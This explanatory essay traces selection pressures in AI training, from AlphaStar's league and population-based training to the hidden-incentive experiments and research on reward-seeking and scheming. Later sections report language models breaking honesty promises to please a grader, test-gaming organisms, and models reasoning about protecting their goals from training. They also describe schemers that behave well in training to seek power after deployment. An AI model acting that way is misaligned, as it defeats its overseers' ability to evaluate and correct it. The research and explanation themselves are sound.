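In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first AI system to reach the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its agents trained against one another and against hundreds of saved versions of themselves, which DeepMind collectively called the league. Strategies appear in the league, dominate for a while and fade, much as they would in an evolving population. But the final league never used wins to decide which agents to copy, unlike DeepMind's earlier Capture the Flag system, in which agents copied the networks of those that did better.

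A StarCraft player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. There are three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), each with its own units. A match takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and the main reward comes only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An agent that began by acting at random would almost never find a good plan. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore started every agent from a network trained to imitate humans in 971,000 recorded games. That network already played better than 84% of human players.

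### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponent is always at the right level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that this helped to produce superhuman agents for chess and Go. But an agent can beat its latest version without getting better, because in some games A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* uses rock-paper-scissors to show how an agent that adapts to its latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. An agent that prefers rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, yet the fourth is no better than the first. StarCraft's units counter one another in a similar way, so agents trained on it can have the same problem.

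An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the record of past moves starts with one rock and the agent keeps adding its best answer to the whole record, it adds paper until there are one rock and three papers. Scissors then becomes the best answer. Later switches take increasingly long, and the record approaches one third of each move, a mixture that no opponent can exploit, called a Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

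In StarCraft this remedy wastes a great many games on old versions that the agent beats nearly every time. AlphaStar's version, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), picks harder opponents more often. If A is the learning agent and C is the set of saved players, A meets player B with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_{C′ ∈ C} f(P[A beats C′])

The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is A's win rate and a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose that A beats three saved players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2 their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so the hardest player gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games. Other weightings divide the games differently:

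| Weighting | Player A beats 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (fictitious self-play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^½ | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

A player that A always beats gets no games. The last weighting favours evenly matched opponents, and AlphaStar used it for struggling agents, since an agent learns little from losing every game.

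Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting, with one map, only Protoss players and shorter training. They measured strength by Elo, a rating based on results, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over time:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
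| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced an agent that was almost as strong as the best one but lost more than half its games against some earlier version of itself. Mixing in prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) fixed this without making the agent weaker.

### Three roles

An agent can still only learn to counter strategies that it meets. The league therefore had agents whose job was to find weaknesses in the others. Each of the 12 learning agents had one of three roles:

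| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all saved players; 15% PFSP against forgotten players and old main exploiters | Main agents, current or past | PFSP against all saved players |
| When the program saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After wins in over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After wins in over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
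| Reset after saving | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

"Forgotten" players are past main agents that the current one can no longer beat. If there are none, and no past exploiter is a threat, that 15% goes to self-play. A reset replaces the agent's parameters with those of the original human-imitation network. The saved copy stays in the league as an opponent but never learns again.

A main exploiter looks for flaws in the current main agents, including flaws that other opponents don't share. If it wins fewer than 20% of its games, it can train against their earlier versions first. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can handle. Resets keep both kinds of exploiter varied because each new attempt starts from the broad range of human play rather than from the last successful strategy.

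Training took 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each agent, and produced almost 900 saved players. DeepMind then had the main agents play anonymously on the game's official server, where they reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

A second comparison in the simplified setting shows what the exploiters contributed:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
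|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

By the paper's rating formula, an agent with a 284-point lead would win about two-thirds of its games. Relative population performance compares whole leagues by taking the least exploitable mixture of players from each and measuring how well one mixture does against the other. The exploiters changed this figure far more than they changed the Elo ratings. This may be partly because exploiters are members of the league, so a league with exploiters has more specialists to include in its mixture.

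The final league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. These counts include only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The exploiters supplied the circular counter-strategies, while the main agents, which had to face all of them, mostly improved without cycling.

### Winning brings matches, not offspring

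The final league doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which require successful variants to leave more offspring. Its players vary, compete, and become more or less prominent according to their results, but the successful ones don't leave more offspring.

A main agent keeps learning whether it wins or loses. A main exploiter always returns to the imitation network after the program saves it, and a league exploiter does so at random. Within each role, an agent's chance of passing on what it has learned therefore doesn't depend on how good it is, so the covariance in the Price equation between success and number of learning descendants is zero. Timing works slightly against successful exploiters, because one that quickly passes the 70% threshold reaches its reset sooner, while a weak one keeps learning until its time runs out.

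A saved player that beats the main agent gets more matches against it. One that wins 80% of the time may take up most of the agent's PFSP games, but it serves only as an opponent, and its parameters aren't copied into a new learner. As the main agent learns to beat it by gradient descent, the player's share of the matches shrinks. The player stays in storage, so it doesn't go extinct, and it gets more games if the main agent starts losing to it again.

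The resets also cut lineages short. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, estimate that a main exploiter started again about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days. An exploiter's lineage therefore had little time to accumulate changes, and it had no rival branches for selection to choose between. Only the main agents learned continuously for 44 days, each as a single learner with saved snapshots. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the three roles, names the reset function "mutate". A reset is almost the opposite of a biological mutation, because it discards what would be inherited rather than altering it slightly.

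### The January version

An earlier version of AlphaStar was closer to evolution. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each, although it could see more of the map at once than a human can. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, also titled *AlphaStar*, new competitors joined that version's league by branching from existing ones, which stayed on as frozen opponents. One competitor could therefore have several descendants that inherited its skills and kept learning.

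Each agent also had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, and another might have to beat a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit. The league ran for 14 days, and DeepMind drew the final AlphaStar agent from the league's Nash distribution, the least exploitable mixture of its players.

Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, analysed this version as an evolutionary algorithm. They called it co-evolutionary because each agent's success depended on the others, and counted it as a quality diversity method, which searches for many different kinds of good solution instead of a single best one. They also took the league to be using population-based training, which would mean Lamarckian inheritance and selection in the full sense. DeepMind said that the league built on ideas from population-based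 training, but did not explain how it chose which competitors to branch. The January league meets all of Lewontin's conditions if strong agents branched more often, but if every agent branched equally often, it had lineages without selection among them.

The final league, which Vinyals and colleagues described later that year, had no branching from winners, so the analysis doesn't apply to it. It also started only from networks trained on human games, not from agents left over from earlier experiments. DeepMind therefore got its strongest result after removing most of what had made the system look evolutionary. But the researchers changed many other things between the two versions and did not test branching separately, so the result doesn't show that branching was a hindrance.

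### Hostility by assignment, mining by the rules

Each exploiter learns to attack another agent's weak points because of the list of opponents it is given, so exploiters aren't good evidence that populations breed aggression. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, and who aren't trying to win against everyone. An exploiter with a different list would learn to attack something else. In Tierra, by contrast, selection alone led parasites to exploit their hosts, without anyone giving them a target. In later experiments that evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another in a shared memory, the programs also improve through selection, rather than through gradient descent as in AlphaStar.

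AlphaStar's agents also gather resources and hold territory in every game. In the January league, risky early attacks were popular at first, but later strategies included building extra workers for a stronger economy. Acquisitive behaviour thus increased during training, but as a means to winning, because the richer side was more likely to win once agents had learned to survive an early attack.

Agents can also acquire habits by imitation. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human players, who routinely mine resources, and were penalised throughout training for straying too far from human play. A machine can therefore acquire the habits of an evolved species without any selection among machines. If AlphaStar kept mining in games where resources were useless, imitation alone could explain it.

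### Lineages return in smaller leagues

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to copy AlphaStar's league with far less computing power, using only Zerg players on a single map. Within five days, nearly all the league's agents relied on the same few units. An exploiter that restarted from a policy trained to imitate humans took a long time to catch up with the main agent, and never did when training periods were short.

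One of their remedies was to start new exploiters from earlier ones. When an "evolutionary exploiter" finishes a training period, its successor starts from the past evolutionary exploiter with the best win rate against the main agent. An "adaptive" version considers the newest members of each branch and, among those that win between 20% and 50% of their games, chooses the one closest to 50%.

Here a player's results do determine whether it has learning descendants, so selection operates again. The adaptive version uses an unusual fitness criterion, under which an exploiter that wins 60% of its games can't be a parent because its win rate is too high. The rule is meant to supply the main agent with many kinds of beatable opponents. With the plain version, the team found that several strong exploiters with similar strategies could join the league in quick succession and disrupt the main agent's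 training.

The new league kept a much wider range of units, and after 33 days its main agent beat a master-level human by four games to one. It is unclear how much of this was due to selection, because the team also dropped league exploiters and added exploiters that started from six networks trained on particular human strategies, and it only compared all the changes together with AlphaStar's arrangement.

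In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent group, found a related weakness in their own copy of AlphaStar, described in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. Late in training, its exploiters could no longer find flaws in the main agent. The group kept the original kind of exploiter and added others that each followed a particular human opening until the next reset. Some of the new exploiters refined openings that already worked well for the main agent, and always restarted from its latest parameters. The rest practised openings that the main agent executed badly, and restarted from parameters learned by imitating humans.

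The exploiters that restart from the main agent inherit a great deal, but always from that one parent, so there is inheritance without competition between parents. The three systems differ in where a new exploiter comes from:

| League | A reset exploiter starts from | Do results decide which player is the parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues | The human-imitation network | No |
| Han and colleagues, evolutionary exploiters | The past exploiter with the best record against the main agent | Yes |
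| Huang and colleagues, exploiters refining proven openings | The current main agent | No |

Huang and colleagues also trained agents to predict what the opponent was building out of sight, and rewarded scouting that improved the prediction. After ten days of training with equal resources, their main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player in either league. The copied AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1%. The full run lasted 50 days and produced 768 saved players. Its main agent then played 20 games against each of three professionals, drawing two series 10–10 and winning the other 12–8. It led early in every series but lost ground as the humans learned its habits. AlphaStar's anonymous matches had not tested whether opponents could adapt to it in this way. Huang and colleagues note that some Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar in those matches with unusual strategies,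 such as an early rush with cannons.

Later systems have used parts of the league in smaller games. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a simple fighting game, includes agents that spend 80% of their games in self-play and the rest on PFSP with p = ½, but with only one agent's own past versions as opponents. In *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, a new version joins a fixed-size pool only if its rating beats that of the weakest member, which it replaces. This is culling in Godfrey-Smith's sense, because ratings decide which players survive, but the survivors are frozen and have no offspring.

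### Language models play themselves

Researchers who train language models on games have mostly used self-play without a league. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, mainly to see whether the skills would transfer. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) replaces the board games with tasks that one model both sets and answers.

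*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the three SPIRAL games to 29 families by having language models write new games. Its 4-billion-parameter model improved from 45.5% to 62.5% on 13 benchmarks by imitating a larger model's games, and then to 64.9% by playing against itself, so most of the gain came from imitation. These methods each train one network against itself, without a population of networks competing to be copied.

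The choice of opponent still matters. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the trained model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They concluded that it had learned to exploit one player's habits. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse for team games. A small model did best on unfamiliar games when it trained as one player, with frozen teammates, against a fixed, stronger model. With self-play it improved just as fast at first but fell behind over longer training. A fixed opponent may be less of a problem when it is hard to beat and the games involve several players, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

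Two other experiments from November 2026 show how narrow the resulting skills can be. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) used league self-play to train small agents for the card game Exploding Kittens, and the agents beat openly available language models. The agent that trained more often against fixed outside opponents, and less often against copies of itself, did best against four unfamiliar opponents but was one of the weakest against other trained agents. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game played in text, a teacher model writes a handbook for the player after each round of games. Each handbook contained a counter to whatever the training opponent had built, and only some of these counters worked against other opponents. That result rests on a single run for each player and opponent, but it is consistent with the AlphaStar exploiters, which specialized in beating the opponents their designers gave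 them.

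## Whether agents can influence their own selection: the hidden-incentive experiments

Every StarCraft match starts afresh, so nothing an AlphaStar agent left on the map could make its next match easier. Many systems outside games have no such reset. For example, a news site's recommendation program might be scored on how well it predicts which articles people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, because readers who dislike their recommendations leave and those who stay may be easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes like this, which an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such changes need not be harmful; a good collision warning causes one when it makes the driver brake.

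In the hidden-incentive experiments, adding PBT to a learning method could lead it to exploit such changes, even though the designers had not altered the score. This complicates the earlier point that selection by a human-set score favours hoarding only if hoarding raises the score. Some behaviour raises the score only later, and whether it is favoured then depends on whether the training method can pick up a delayed benefit.

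### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

On the news site, a program has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. If the program learns only from the current click, its training doesn't account for the effect on tomorrow's audience, so the incentive stays hidden. PBT may reveal the incentive because it compares whole programs after they have run for a while. Even then, a program may not learn to act on it, because working out which articles repel which readers could be too hard.

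It is hard to tell from good behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden or the learner is too weak to act on it, so Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

### A game against one's past self

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player is the same agent one step earlier. Its reward depends on its last two choices:

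| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting pays 1/2 more now. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so over two steps it comes out 1/2 ahead. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a step and one that always defects earns −1/2. If an agent defects with probability p, its average reward is

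(1 − p) − (1 − p)/2 − 1/2 = −p/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, the second is the penalty for cooperating now, and the third is a fixed penalty on every step.

The team set γ, the weight on later rewards, to zero so that the agents would ignore the future. Each agent's policy was a single adjustable number that determined its probability of defecting. An agent that learns as intended should end up always defecting. Defection is the right answer here because cooperation stands for any investment in future conditions that the designers did not ask for, such as reshaping an audience.

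Agents trained without PBT almost always passed the test by defecting, but large populations trained with PBT often learned to cooperate. Ordinary learning pushes every agent towards defection because defecting gives more reward at each step. PBT compares agents by their reward on the last step before copying, which is higher on average for agents that have been cooperating all along. Copying these agents spreads cooperation, even though the learners give no weight to future reward. PBT also copies learning rates, and a cooperator with a low learning rate would take longer to learn to defect.

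The effect grew with the size of the population, which the team varied from 10 to 1,000 agents. The agents' starting policies were random, so a larger population gave PBT more extreme agents to copy. By a rough calculation, the most cooperative of 10 agents would typically begin by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. More frequent rounds of copying also strengthened the effect.

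Selection overcame gradient learning here partly because the agents were so simple. Even the weak selection in a round of PBT can be enough to change a single parameter.

### Sacrificing a prediction

The other test involves only prediction, where a learner is not supposed to influence anything. A program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly 0 next time instead of varying.

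This trick raises the expected squared error on a number with variance 1 from 1 to 1.25, because the program predicts 0.5 instead of 0. At the next step, it removes the variance of the other number, σ², from the error, so it lowers the total error if σ² is greater than 0.25. Plain gradient descent did not learn the trick, because the error falls only after the step that the program is learning from. PBT with a large population often learned it.

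### Why cooperation survives copying at every step

PBT may favor cooperation partly because it judges agents over a longer period than ordinary learning does. But some cooperation persisted even when PBT copied agents after every step, which made the two periods equal. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also favors cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so is probably receiving the benefit.

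They illustrate this with five agents that don't learn. All of them cooperate until A switches to defecting, and after each step PBT overwrites the lowest scorer with the highest. The team describes the first two steps, and the same rule gives the rest:

| Step | A | B | Other three | PBT then copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A over B |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | B over A |
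| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over A |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over A |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over B |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over B |

Defection spreads once, because each new defector scores well when it cooperated on the previous step. From step 3, both defectors also defected on the previous step, so they score less than the cooperators. By step 7, every agent is cooperating and scoring 0 again.

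In this simplified version, copying at every step preserves whichever behaviour is already common. A lone cooperator among defectors would score −1 on its first step, and PBT would immediately overwrite it, so the copying can't start cooperation.

In one control experiment, Krueger and colleagues tested whether the outer loop's longer time horizon could explain the cooperation. They replaced PBT with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one, so PBT is not the only outer loop that can reveal the hidden incentive.

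A test of the correlation dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. With the discount factor γ at zero, the estimate is the average immediate reward so far. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. Of 30 such agents, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time. Their two estimates stayed close together, at about −0.07. Whenever the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, and every defection after the first earns −1/2. This pulls the estimate for defecting back down, and the agent returns to cooperating.

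The Q-learning result depended on the agents' starting conditions. The experimenters gave each agent a false memory of having earned −1/2 by defecting, and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this, every agent learned to defect. The control shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but it is poor evidence that this happens often.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses these experiments to distinguish two meanings of a training episode. Designers usually mean a natural unit such as a game or a conversation. The second meaning is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences. This period shapes the model's incentives, and it can be longer than the natural unit. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which a program selects the one that does best in the final game.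 If doing badly in early games could help an agent in the last, selection would favour doing badly in them, even though every game looks like a separate episode. But Carlsmith thinks that outer loops like this one may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated the news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The program was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. At each step, a reader arrived, the program put one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicked on something. Readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Seeing a topic at the top also increased their interest in it.

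The team ran 20 trials, each with a population of 20 programs, and ran each one with and without PBT from the same random starting points. PBT selected on accuracy every ten steps and copied only the networks, leaving the hyperparameters unchanged. It made the programs accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster and the readers' interests change faster and further.

More accurate programs might change their readers more whether or not they were trained with PBT, so it is fairer to compare programs of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, programs trained with PBT caused more drift in both the mix of readers and the readers' interests, but at low accuracy they caused less. The team interprets this to mean that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

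The simulation is weaker evidence than the unit tests. The team wrote the rules by which readers change, and one type of reader usually took over the site within a few hundred steps. The results also held only when the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests. It still shows that PBT can speed up a harmful side effect while improving the accuracy that designers would be watching.

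### Context swapping

The team's remedy, context swapping, rotates N learners through N copies of the environment. Each learner takes one step in a copy and then moves on to the next, so a learner that cooperates improves conditions for whichever learner arrives after it. If N is greater than the number of steps between PBT's rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same environment before PBT compares the scores.

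Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology roughly explains why this works. A costly act tends to spread if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the actor, and r measures how closely the recipient resembles the actor compared with an average member of the population. Cooperation in the game has b = 1 and c = 1/2, so r must exceed 1/2. An agent that stays put receives the benefit of its own cooperation, which makes r close to 1. Moving the agents brings r close to 0, since the benefit then usually goes to an unrelated agent. The rule is only approximate here because PBT ranks scores.

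Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level without PBT in both unit tests. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from cooperating, except in small populations with short intervals between copying. With ten learners and copying at every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Frequent copying in a small population makes neighbours more likely to be copies of one another, which may have kept some of the benefit of cooperating within a lineage. Random drift may also have contributed.

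On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under PBT, and it hampered learning without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site become increasingly different, so a program that has adapted to one audience is repeatedly moved to others. This seriously limits the method, because real audiences, markets and shared codebases will rarely come in interchangeable copies.

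### Playing dead

Selection can also favour influence over a test itself, as Charles Ofria found with digital organisms. Ofria co-developed Avida, a Tierra-like system in which organisms run faster if they perform certain computations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes Ofria's experiment on how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster.

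After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

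Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the computations that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still replicate faster afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

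The organisms did not know they were being tested. Some mutants happened to stop replicating when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test while it removed their faster competitors. Ofria set the screening rule, but outside the test, fast replication still produced more offspring. The most successful organisms were therefore those that stopped during the test and replicated quickly the rest of the time.

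### What such influence requires

An agent's effect on its surroundings can help it get copied only if the effect lasts until the program evaluates the agent. Enough of the benefit must also go to the agent's own lineage rather than to its rivals. For selection to favor the tendency to produce the effect, that tendency must vary among agents and pass to their copies.

Most of the systems discussed so far do not meet the first condition, because every match or game starts from scratch. The condition would be much easier to meet if agents kept money, memory or territory between evaluations. An agent could then benefit from gathering more than its current task needed, even if its score did not include what it held.

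The benefit can also last but be shared by the whole population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software. Its score compared each program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all its peers received perfect scores. The deletion corrupted the selection process but gave that candidate no advantage over its peers. Under PBT, which ranks agents, an agent could in principle gain by harming rivals as well as by helping itself, provided that they shared an environment.

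### Selection among motivations

The agents in all these experiments influenced their selection blindly. To do so deliberately, an agent would have to know that a selection process exists, have some idea of what it favours, and foresee how its own actions would affect the result. Blind influence has to arise by chance and then spread over many rounds, whereas a model with the necessary knowledge might attempt deliberate influence at its first opportunity, even if it were not part of a population.

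In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) treat a single AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations inside it that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions. To predict which patterns will end up in control, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph that leads from the AI's actions, through results such as passing a software test, to reward, and then to a pattern's influence over the finished model. Training most favours the patterns whose actions do most to increase their own later influence.

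By Godfrey-Smith's standard this is trial and error rather than reproduction, because the patterns leave no offspring. But it has the same structure as the hidden-incentive tests, in which behaviour spreads by causing its own selection. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that would do equally well in a simple version of their graph:

| Motivation | What it seeks | Likely behaviour after training |
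|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence over the finished model, for its own sake | Continues to follow whatever is being rewarded or selected |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that such influence would serve | Tries to gain long-term power |
| A kludge | Several narrower aims that together earn high reward | Depends on the mixture |

All three produce the same behaviour during training, so good results there do not distinguish them. Scheming is Bostrom's instrumental convergence applied to the training process, and it requires no evolved drive. A schemer behaves well in training so that it will be deployed and can then seek power to serve its long-term goal.

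Selection doesn't fully determine a model's motivations, because training never optimises behaviour completely. They also depend on what the model started with, including the habits it learned from human text. Simple motivations may be easier for a network to represent, and those that need less reasoning may be faster to act on. Many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes it more likely, but a schemer has to do extra reasoning and may misjudge its situation.

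Developers add another outer loop when they test a model, decide whether to release it, and change the training if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that this process should weed out simple reward-seekers, which will misbehave if a test convincingly offers reward for misbehaviour. This process may spare models that care about being deployed, since they have a reason to look good in tests. Ofria's first test had a similar weakness, because it removed only the organisms that revealed their speed.

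*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers whether models that already seek reward will care about reward in later episodes. When episodes affect one another, a model often has to give up reward in the current episode to help a later one, so reinforcement learning should discourage it from doing so. This matches the behaviour of the agents without PBT, which learned to defect. The post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that near-future reward-seekers will care only about the current episode, and divides the other 45% between those that would hide their concern for later episodes during training and those that would not. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and an outer loop that copied whole models could make longer-term concerns more likely, as PBT did in the game.

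*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, says that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". It also predicts that culture will shape AI motivations once AI systems can exchange ideas and remember them for long periods, much as culture explains much of what humans want.

### Tests in language models

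*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The team used documents instead of prompts because models sometimes recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

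They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
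| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided more with the grader when its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Their choices between other parties changed little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to everything in the documents. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

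This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model track the criterion that selects its behaviour, even without a population. It doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish such a model from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. The experiment also didn't give the models a way to change the selection process, which the agents in the hidden-incentive tests had.

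Some recent models do reason about how training might shape them. Apollo's Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, whether training might reinforce what it is about to do. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including cases where the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce and cases where it considered the effect but went ahead. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers would want the goals it was protecting, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals its developers would not want.

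## Populations sharing scarce resources: whether selection makes agents take more

In the hidden-incentive experiments, each agent could change only its own later scores, but agents that share an environment can also change one another's. If a program copies the highest-ranking agents, lowering a rival's score can help an agent as much as raising its own. Selection may then favour agents that harm their rivals, even where learning from their own reward would not teach them to.

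### Getting ahead by holding others back

Suppose that five agents each choose between two actions. Sharing gives every agent 1 point, including the one that shares. Grabbing gives the actor 0.5 points and costs each of the other four agents 1 point. The scores depend on how many agents grab:

| Agents that grab | Score of each sharer | Score of each grabber |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
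| 4 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 5 | – | −3.5 |

An agent that learns from its own reward will share, because switching from grabbing to sharing always earns it another half point. But every grabber scores 1.5 points more than every sharer, so a program that keeps replacing the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest will spread grabbing until all five agents grab. Each then scores −3.5, compared with 5 if they all shared.

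Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it hurts the actor as well as its victims. Whether selection favours it depends largely on how much of the population it hurts. Suppose that the agents play in groups of g, drawn at random from a population of N. Grabbing instead of sharing costs an agent 0.5 points and costs each of its g − 1 partners 2 points. Averaged over all N − 1 rivals, the loss is 2(g − 1)/(N − 1), so the agent gains on its average rival only if

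2(g − 1)/(N − 1) > 0.5

With groups of five, this holds in populations of up to 16 but not in a population of 50, where most rivals are in other groups and lose nothing. If the program scores each member in a separate environment, g is 1 and an agent can't harm its rivals. Relatedness also removes the advantage, because five grabbers that are copies of one another score −3.5 each and lose to any group of sharers elsewhere in the population. The formula is only approximate when selection is by rank, because rank ignores the size of a lead.

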